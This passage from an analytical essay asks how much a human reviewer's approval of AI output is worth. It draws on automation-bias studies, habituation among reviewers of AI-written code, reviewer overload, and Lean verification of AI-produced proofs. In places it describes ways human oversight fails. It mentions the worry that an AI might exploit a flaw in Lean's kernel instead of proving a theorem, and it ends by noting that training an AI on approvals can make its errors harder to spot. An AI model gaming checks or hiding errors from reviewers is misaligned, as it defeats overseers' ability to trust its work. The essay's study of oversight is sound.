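| Dermatologists, before seeing the AI's answer (Küper and colleagues) | 67.3% | up to 49.0% | 1.38 | 92.5% |
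| Dermatologists, after seeing it | 70.5% | up to 56.1% | 1.26 | 91.9% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | 83.5% | 50.0% | 1.67 | 93.8% |

The "up to" figures count every incorrect answer as agreement with the AI. Some radiologists may have chosen a third category, and some dermatologists left the slider near the middle, so the true ratios for those two studies could be higher.

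With that allowance, the inexperienced radiologists come very close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. They rejected a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions, so they weren't copying it blindly.

The two rows for the dermatologists show that seeing the AI's answer made them slightly more accurate overall, but made their agreement with it slightly weaker evidence that it was correct. They paid the AI's answer little attention. Pilditch and colleagues calculated the same trade-off for two human experts, but the dermatologists gained and lost much less than the calculation assumed.

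This table is a poor basis for ranking professions. The researchers chose which errors the AI made, and Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel without verifying their credentials.

### Why do some reviewers hold out?

Experience helped in the image-reading studies. The very experienced radiologists caught at least twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and the most experienced aneurysm readers didn't react to false alarms at all. More experienced dermatologists also trusted the AI less and were better at keeping their correct answers. But even the best radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, and Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience when people judged heart sounds. Confidence with technology didn't help in the same way. The teachers who had it deferred significantly more to a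 harsh AI mark than to a colleague's, while the less confident showed no clear difference, though Goulas and colleagues warn that such comparisons between subgroups are uncertain.

The AI's error rate does not by itself explain how often reviewers follow it. Clinicians using Choudhury and colleagues' system kept accepting half of its errors, even though it was wrong more than half the time and they were told so after every case. The dermatologists mostly ignored their AI, which was wrong only a fifth of the time. Sánchez points out that the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare. They may check less as they come to trust a system that is almost always right, which is the subject of the next section.

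A low error rate can also hide how often reviewers accept the AI's mistakes. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from the AI model DeepSeek-R1, they made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. In 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), they had been right without AI and were wrong with it. Patients benefit overall from that trade-off. But someone relying on the physicians' approval needs to know what share of the model's mistakes they accepted. The 4.1% is instead a share of all readings, and the model was right in most of those. The 33 were mostly borderline cases, often with ambiguous wording in the report, where a physician would have had little basis for rejecting the model's answer.

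How sure reviewers are of themselves compared with the AI seems to matter more. The heart-sound physicians and the dermatologists had similar tasks. Both chose between two answers, and the dermatologists, like half of the physicians, committed to one before seeing the AI's. But the dermatologists averaged more than 15 years' experience in their specialty, and the researchers had told them that the AI was wrong one time in five. Nearly half of the heart-sound group had no professional experience, and the group believed that the AI was 96% accurate. When they disagreed with it, they had some reason to think the mistake was theirs. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

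Sánchez proposes that the effort of checking also matters, but calls this a hypothesis because none of the trials tested it. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a spot on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at it. In one trial, this raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check, because the doctor has to go through much the same reasoning as she would to make the diagnosis herself. An easy check isn't enough by itself, however. The Greek teachers had the student's correct answers marked in front of them, and many still gave the wrong mark.

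The idea does fit the eye-tracking result. A radiologist can judge a marked spot by looking at it, but she has to search the whole image to check that an AI was right to mark nothing. The retailer's analyst faced the second kind of check, because the report didn't mention the missing customers. She would have had to work through the analysis from the start to find them.

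## Does checking decline as reviewers come to trust the AI?

Working through an analysis from the start takes time, and the better the AI becomes, the less often the analyst will find anything wrong. Suppose for now that she owns the retail business, so she bears the whole cost of a bad decision. A careful check takes $20 worth of her time and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses costs her $1,000. Checking then pays only if

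$$\text{error rate}\times\text{catch rate}\times\text{loss from a missed error}>\text{cost of checking}$$

If the AI gets 10% of its analyses wrong, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $80 on average. At an error rate of 2.5%, it saves the $20 it costs. Below that rate, she would do better to approve everything without reading it. In the table, as before, she is assumed to approve 95% of correct work when she checks.

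| AI's error rate | Average saving from a $20 check | Does she check? | Reader's confidence before approval | Reader's confidence after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | Yes | 90% | 97.7% |
| 5% | $40 | Yes | 95% | 98.9% |
| 3% | $24 | Yes | 97% | 99.4% |
| 2% | $16 | No | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5% | $4 | No | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Once the AI's error rate drops below 2.5%, the owner stops checking, so her approval adds no evidence that an analysis is correct. Approved work can therefore get worse as the AI improves. When the AI is wrong 3% of the time, about 6.5 in 1,000 approved analyses are wrong, but when it is wrong 2% of the time, 20 in 1,000 are. The owner is still better off, because her cost per analysis falls from $26 for checks and missed errors to $20 for missed errors alone. But someone else who relies on her approvals gets more errors and none of the saved time.

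A real reviewer probably wouldn't stop checking so abruptly. She might keep checking the reports that look odd, or one report in four. The model also leaves out the harm of rejecting correct work, and including it would make the reviewer stop slightly sooner.

An employee usually stops checking much sooner, because she bears only part of the loss. If a missed error costs the retailer $1,000 but costs the analyst only $100, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the error rate below which she stops checking rises from 2.5% to 25%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, each $20 check would save the retailer $80 on average but the analyst only $8.

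The retailer could pay her for good results, but this gets expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose the retailer pays a bonus for every correct analysis. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check raises the chance of a correct result by 8 percentage points, so a $250 bonus just covers the $20. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus has to be $2,500, and the retailer would pay it on 99 analyses in 100 even if she checked nothing.

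Her decision also depends on what she thinks the error rate is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort. An owner who thinks the AI is wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 5%, will stop checking too early. She then won't find the errors that could have corrected her estimate.

### Complacency in the control room

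Long before language models, researchers who study how people work with machines worried that operators monitor usually reliable systems too little, a problem they call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

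In 2008, Bahner and colleagues measured checking directly. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system while a computer aid diagnosed its faults. To check a diagnosis, participants had to call up readings, so the researchers could count how many of the necessary readings each person had viewed. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in another. Those who followed it had generally checked too little.

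Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same kind of simulation to test how checking changes with experience. They proposed that operators come to trust a reliable aid and check it less, and that when nothing goes wrong, they check even less. Students who had only seen the aid succeed did come to trust it more, but over two hours they still looked up about 92% of the readings they needed, with no significant decline. Students who had seen the aid fail once at the start looked up about 97%, and continued to do so as their trust recovered.

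That single early failure made a large difference at the end of the session, when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis without warning. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, nine followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row beforehand made no significant difference.

The students received a flat €70, so the simple effort model predicts far less checking than they did. But most of the checks took only a few mouse clicks. In another experiment in the same paper, checking declined for complex faults, where verifying a diagnosis meant intervening in the system and watching the result. The decline was clearest among people using the most automated aid. Checking an AI's data analysis is much more like this laborious checking than like a few mouse clicks. Manzey and colleagues also point out that they compressed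 a process that takes months or years in real jobs into a few hours.

Some students looked at the evidence without taking it in. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of them had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen. A log showing that the analyst opened the AI's code and scrolled to the end would therefore give her manager little assurance that she had checked it.

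### Rare errors are easier to miss

The effort model fixes the catch rate at 80% while the reviewer keeps checking, but the rate may fall as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A searcher's report that an image is clear would have a likelihood ratio of at most 14 in the first case and at most 3.3 in the second.

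*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and has proved hard to reduce. Rewards help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

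Boredom may explain much of it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among letter Ls more than 1,400 times, and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate and took longer to decide that there was no target. So a reviewer who spends a long time on a piece of work isn't necessarily being careful.

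*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the rare-target effect to AI, arguing that highly accurate output could become harder to verify because its few remaining errors are easy to miss. If an improvement in the AI lowered the analyst's catch rate from 80% to 60%, checking would stop being worthwhile once the error rate fell below 3.3%, rather than 2.5%. But the evidence for the rare-target effect comes from experiments on visual search, and the effect could be much smaller for an analyst who recalculates a result than for someone scanning for a shape.

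### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

The best field evidence on how reviewers' behaviour changes comes from open-source software, where people review AI agents' proposed changes, called pull requests, before they become part of a program. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of these pull requests from about seven months of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents.

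Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their experience and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, the share of reviews that formally asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

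The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The AI's changes weren't getting smaller either. A reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which is a reason to doubt that the trend simply reflects better AI models arriving during the year.

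### Habit or justified trust?

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after a series of uneventful approvals. Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed stable wrote about as many as before. They argue that if the growing trust were justified, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as closely.

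This argument is weaker than it looks. Comments record what reviewers objected to or asked about, and better code gives them less to object to, so the same pattern would appear if the code had improved and the reviewers had read every line. Reviewers can also check less when their trust is justified. In the effort model, a perfectly rational reviewer checks less when errors become rare, and her approvals lose their value as evidence whether or not her trust was justified.

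The comparison with human-written code has a similar limitation, because an improvement in the AI would also raise approvals of AI-written code without raising approvals of human-written code. The link between approvals and each reviewer's experience is harder to explain by AI improvement, but people may learn which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite research showing that people who take part in reviewing AI-written changes are often steering the agent rather than judging its code independently. A reviewer who steers the agent could see better code as she gained experience, and would be right to approve more of it.

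Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Without one, their figures are consistent with very different accounts of what happened. In a hypothetical example, reviewers start by approving 50% of good changes and 10% of bad ones.

| | Changes that are good | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | All changes approved | Approved changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
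| At first | 45% | 50% | 10% | 28% | 80% |
| Later, if the code improved | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% | 95% |
| Later, if reviewers checked less | 45% | 50% | 35% | 42% | 54% |

Approvals rise from 28% to 42% in both histories. By the end, an approved change is very likely to be correct in one history but only slightly more likely than not in the other.

Both kinds of reviewer probably exist. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about approving an AI agent's plan before it writes any code. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or simply approved them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but later inspected the code line by line, which is sensible, since the later check makes a mistake in the plan less harmful. Another said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

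### When there is more to review

Reviewers may also check less because they have too much to do, however much they trust the AI. In the effort model, a heavy workload raises the cost of checking because time spent on one item leaves less for others. If the cost doubles to $40, the owner stops checking at an error rate of 5%.

Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, say AI has reversed how the work on an office report is divided. The drafter used to do about 80% of it and the reviewer 20%. Now someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour or less, and an expert needs hours to correct it. Overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang base this on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so their percentages are impressions.

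Reviewers in open-source projects seem to have the same shortage of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code review in AI research repositories as the share of changes with detectable traces of AI rose from zero in early 2024 to 17%. People wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code on both AI-written and human-written changes. Growing trust in AI doesn't easily explain the drop for human-written changes. AI-written changes were also less likely to receive a formal human review, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so it may have depended more on who submitted the code than on whether they used AI.

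Some companies have stopped using human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Anyone using that code at least knows that no human approved it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of a rising workload. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half.

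The company coped partly by having people review less. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but with twice the load they would have needed much more time to read everything as carefully as before. AI reviewers took on more of the reviewing, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

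Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. The decline at this company therefore looks more like a result of overload than of trust in the AI, though the comparison is imperfect because the company chose which changes to label as AI-written.

### Do reversals reveal the errors that reviewers missed?

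If much weaker review had let many more serious errors through, developers would probably have undone more changes afterwards. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It also counts against assuming that less human checking must quickly lead to worse software.

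It's much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching errors. A missed error leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of fixing it. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

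People may also notice fewer errors when fewer of them read the code. Suppose that 10 faulty changes in every 1,000 get past review, and developers later find and reverse three of them. If review weakens and 20 get through, but developers still find only three, the share of all changes that are reversed stays the same. Fast growth in output can also hide a problem, because reversals come after the changes they undo. A company then divides this month's reversals by this month's changes, which outnumber the earlier changes that led to those reversals. Reversals per developer did rise, about 1.4-fold.

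The volume of applications matters to anyone who bears the total harm, such as a public exposed to every approval. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. A person relying on a single approval cares about the error rate instead.

The number of errors that get through depends on both the AI's error rate and the reviewer's false approval rate, so even a perfect count would not separate the two. Suppose the AI used to make 100 errors in 1,000 analyses and the analyst approved 20% of them. The AI now makes 50, and she approves 40%. The manager receives 20 errors in both cases, but the likelihood ratio of the analyst's approval has fallen from 4.75 to about 2.4. The stable reversal rate that He and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the habituation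 that Yu and colleagues suspect. At this company, AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

Reversals are most useful for detecting errors with obvious effects, such as a program crash. The retailer's mistake about the discount offer would probably never lead to a reversal. Once the manager has extended the offer to everyone, he has no customers without it to compare against, so he is unlikely to discover that it doesn't raise spending. If the retailer judged its analyst by how many of her approvals it later reversed, this mistaken approval would count in her favour.

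## What must a reviewer be able to understand and test?

An analyst with enough time and good reason to check carefully might still have approved the discount report, because effort helps only with errors that a reviewer can find. If she has never worked with the retailer's database, she has no reason to suspect that it has no rows for customers who bought nothing. She could read every line of the AI's code without seeing anything wrong.

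A reviewer may also lack access to the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and a trace records its steps.

A missing trace can hide a serious problem. The retailer's AI might have analysed the offer in 20 different ways and reported only the most impressive result. If the offer did nothing, and each analysis independently had a 5% chance of showing a convincing effect by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Even if the code for the reported analysis were flawless, the analyst would need a record of the other 19 to know that she should discount the result.

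In large software projects, the evidence a reviewer needs may not exist. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a short change whose tests have passed. Neither she nor the AI agent has inspected the whole codebase, so she may not be able to tell whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters unless the surrounding system recorded this.

Sometimes a reviewer can check a claim only by redoing at least part of the work. Suppose an AI reads 5,000 customer complaints and reports that most are about delivery. An analyst can confirm that the complaints it quotes are genuine, but to find out whether "most" is right, she has to read complaints herself. A random sample of 100 would tell her the share to within about ten percentage points.

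### Checking against a target and choosing the target

In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson separates two jobs that people often group together as human review. Verification means checking an output against an already specified target, such as checking whether the AI copied a number correctly from a paper. Judgment means choosing the target or which kind of error to tolerate.

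A reviewer's approval of a copied number can be strong evidence that it was copied correctly. Only one number matches the source, the reviewer can see it there, and she will rarely approve a wrong copy if she compares it with the source. But her approval doesn't show that the source was right or that it was the right number to use.

When a task depends on judgement, a reviewer's approval may not be evidence of anything definite. Suppose an AI is sorting 2,000 research abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. On a loose setting it keeps 95 relevant abstracts and 400 irrelevant ones. On a strict setting it keeps 80 relevant and 50 irrelevant. A review of a drug's side effects probably needs the loose setting, while a quick overview could use the strict one. If a reviewer approves the strict setting without knowing what the abstracts are for, we can't say whether she has made a mistake, so her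 catch rate is undefined. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this kind of problem unless somebody makes the decision rule explicit. His argument is conceptual, and he didn't test it on reviewers.

But some choices of method are wrong, including the AI's choice to average only over buyers. If somebody had written down the target as "average spending per customer, including those who bought nothing", the analyst could have checked the report against it by counting the customers. Without a written target, her approval may show only that she would have chosen the same method as the AI. That is weak evidence if everyone with her training would have chosen it, as in Barnett's example of millions of people who all judge a chicken's sex by its strut.

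### Is checking easier than producing?

People often defend human review by saying that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of factorisation. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that 293 × 3,413 = 1,000,009, but finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order would mean ruling out 61 smaller primes before reaching 293. The difference in effort becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. The check works however the AI found the factors, so the reviewer doesn't need to trust the AI.

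But if the AI says that 1,000,003 is prime, the reviewer has no factors to multiply. To check the claim by simple division, she would have to try all 168 primes below 1,000. Faster tests exist, but she would have to understand them or trust somebody who does. Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI has marked nothing on a scan.

A long proof can be hard to check even though each step should follow from earlier ones. One bad step is enough to reject it, but a reader has to understand every step to approve it. Written proofs also skip steps, and filling in a gap can be as hard as finding the argument was. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the reaction of his wife, the complexity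 theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working toward a proof. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. She asked another AI model, Astra, what one key component was for, and it pieced together an answer from claims all over the paper. A reviewer who works this way may learn a lot, but her approval still depends partly on an AI.

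Checking a literature review involves both easy and very hard tasks. It usually takes a minute to find out whether a cited paper exists, but people often don't check. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit, led by Maxim Topaz, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. It takes much longer to check that each real source supports the sentence that cites it. To find out whether the review left out an important study, the reviewer has to search the literature herself, which is most of the work of writing the review.

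A reviewer can't check a forecast against the outcome when approving it. If the AI gives the offer a 70% chance of raising spending next quarter, the analyst can check its data and arithmetic, but she can't yet see whether spending rises. Even the outcome won't show whether the forecast was good, because well-judged 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. The manager would need roughly 100 outcomes to tell a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Until then, the analyst's approval is about as strong as evidence as her own forecasting skill, and weaker to the extent that she relied on the AI's judgment.

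### What can Lean check?

Mathematicians can make a long proof much easier to check, more like a factorisation, by rewriting it as computer code. A program called Lean, introduced in 2013, then checks that every step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

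The bottleneck became much worse on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

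The three withdrawn manuscripts are hardly any evidence that Lean works. None had Lean code, but all three failed because of one error. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error would more likely than not have started in one of those even if Lean checked nothing. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a broader record in which, by late November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. That is more encouraging, although people can't retract a paper for an error that nobody has noticed, and few people had understood these proofs. The better reason to trust Lean is that it should reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign, because such an argument contains a step that doesn't follow.

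However, "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena recommends asking four questions, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows what it takes to answer them. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, which he had produced with Anthropic's models, in 17 million lines of Lean code. Within about a day, the volunteers had settled all four questions:

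- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had carefully vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
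- Is the proof valid? Several independent checking programs accepted it.

Computers do most of this, but a reviewer still needs access to a powerful enough one. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who wrote the Xena post to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

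The checking program can have bugs too. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding flaws in it, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit a flaw instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers responded by making it easier to recheck proofs with several kernels. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share mistakes, so extra kernels don't remove the problem by themselves.

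Breitner therefore supervised Anthropic's Claude in writing a kernel called con-leche and a proof that the kernel can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says this rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still introduce a bug, so Breitner also had AI translate the kernel into a different programming language. The proof about con-leche also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. Even so, a false theorem would now have to get past several very different obstacles.

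### What does a person still have to confirm?

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement says what somebody intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If somebody had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be true because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Every step would be valid, but we would learn nothing about Fermat's problem.

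A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 (13%) where the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a theorem came with Lean code would have been wrong in these cases.

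How much a reviewer must read to confirm a statement varies a great deal. The Riemann hypothesis requires very little. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of Alpöge's code, shows that two files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 exist only to prove it. Mathlib doesn't yet define every concept mathematicians use, so some statements require much more. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

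The classification of finite simple groups is harder still to confirm. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in October 2026. The definitions that determine what the Lean statement means run to about 5,600 lines and come from an AI-generated library. Xena reported no known claim that anyone had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to Xena, the best evidence that the Lean statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

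This argument does cover one kind of mistake. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean shouldn't accept a proof of it. But a definition that was too broad, and let in groups that don't belong on the list, would make the theorem weaker without making it false, so a person has to look for that kind of error. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into this form, but they expect a badly done one to cause lasting damage.

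### What does human understanding add?

A startup's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, produced with an Anthropic model, has both kinds of support. The conjecture implies, roughly, that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage over ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson, who helped to pose the problem in 2009, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had a Lean certificate when it was released a month earlier, but apparently nobody had understood the argument by then.

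The experts' understanding adds some certainty, but less than it would without the certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of certified theorems are not what the paper announced, and that experts who work through the proof would notice this nine times in ten. If they never reject a correct result, their approval raises a reader's confidence from 98% to 99.8%. If the proof were uncertified and the reader started at 90%, approval from experts who catch errors at the same rate would raise that confidence to about 98.9%. The experts may catch fewer errors in the certified proof than this assumes, because someone who knows that Lean has accepted a proof may blame herself when a passage makes no sense, much as the heart-sound physicians doubted themselves when they disagreed with a supposedly accurate AI.

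The exposition is better evidence than a signature would be, since it's hard to explain a proof without following it. It also gives other mathematicians an argument they can test, so they don't have to take the four researchers' word for it.

Understanding a correct theorem also helps people avoid drawing the wrong conclusion from it. After the announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of "quantum supremacy", in which quantum computers outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the proof rules out only one type of advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist, and doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Lean could not have caught this mistake because it wasn't in the proof. The retailer's manager could make the same kind of mistake with a correct analysis if he assumed that an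 offer that raised spending for three months would raise it permanently.

Mathematicians often want to understand a proof for reasons that have little to do with certainty. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas, which he thinks will probably take years. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026). Understanding a proof can suggest new methods and questions. These are good reasons to study a proof that nobody doubts, but they don't make an expert's approval stronger evidence that the theorem is true.

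### Does relying on AI erode a reviewer's skill?

A reviewer can't contribute understanding that she has lost, or that she never acquired because an AI did the work from the start. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured skill loss among doctors, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

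Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because nobody randomised the doctors, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a prompt, and so looked less actively when there wasn't one. They could perhaps correct that habit more quickly than a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that there is little evidence on whether these systems improve or erode doctors' skills over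 time.

A drop of that size would matter to someone relying on a reviewer. If the same share of patients had growths in both periods, the doctors' chance of finding one fell by about a fifth. If the retailer's analyst's catch rate fell by the same proportion, it would go from 80% to about 63%. Her approval would then raise the manager's confidence from 90% to about 95.9%, instead of 97.7%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether data analysts lose skill at the same rate as these doctors, or at all.

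In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that evidence of skill loss is also appearing in computer science. She cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure worry about skill loss, and people may be poor judges of their own decline.

Some lost skills turn out not to matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

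That is reassuring for surgeons, but a reviewer needs her skills for the cases where the AI gets something wrong. It is safe for her to lose them only if something else catches the same errors. Lean catches a wrong sign in a formal proof. For the discount report, the retailer would need another way to notice that 1,300 customers were missing, and someone who still understood the data would have to come up with it.

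## What is approval worth when the AI was trained or selected to win it?

A reviewer will approve more wrong work if the AI's errors become harder to see, even if her skills don't decline. Training the AI on her approvals can make its errors harder to see.

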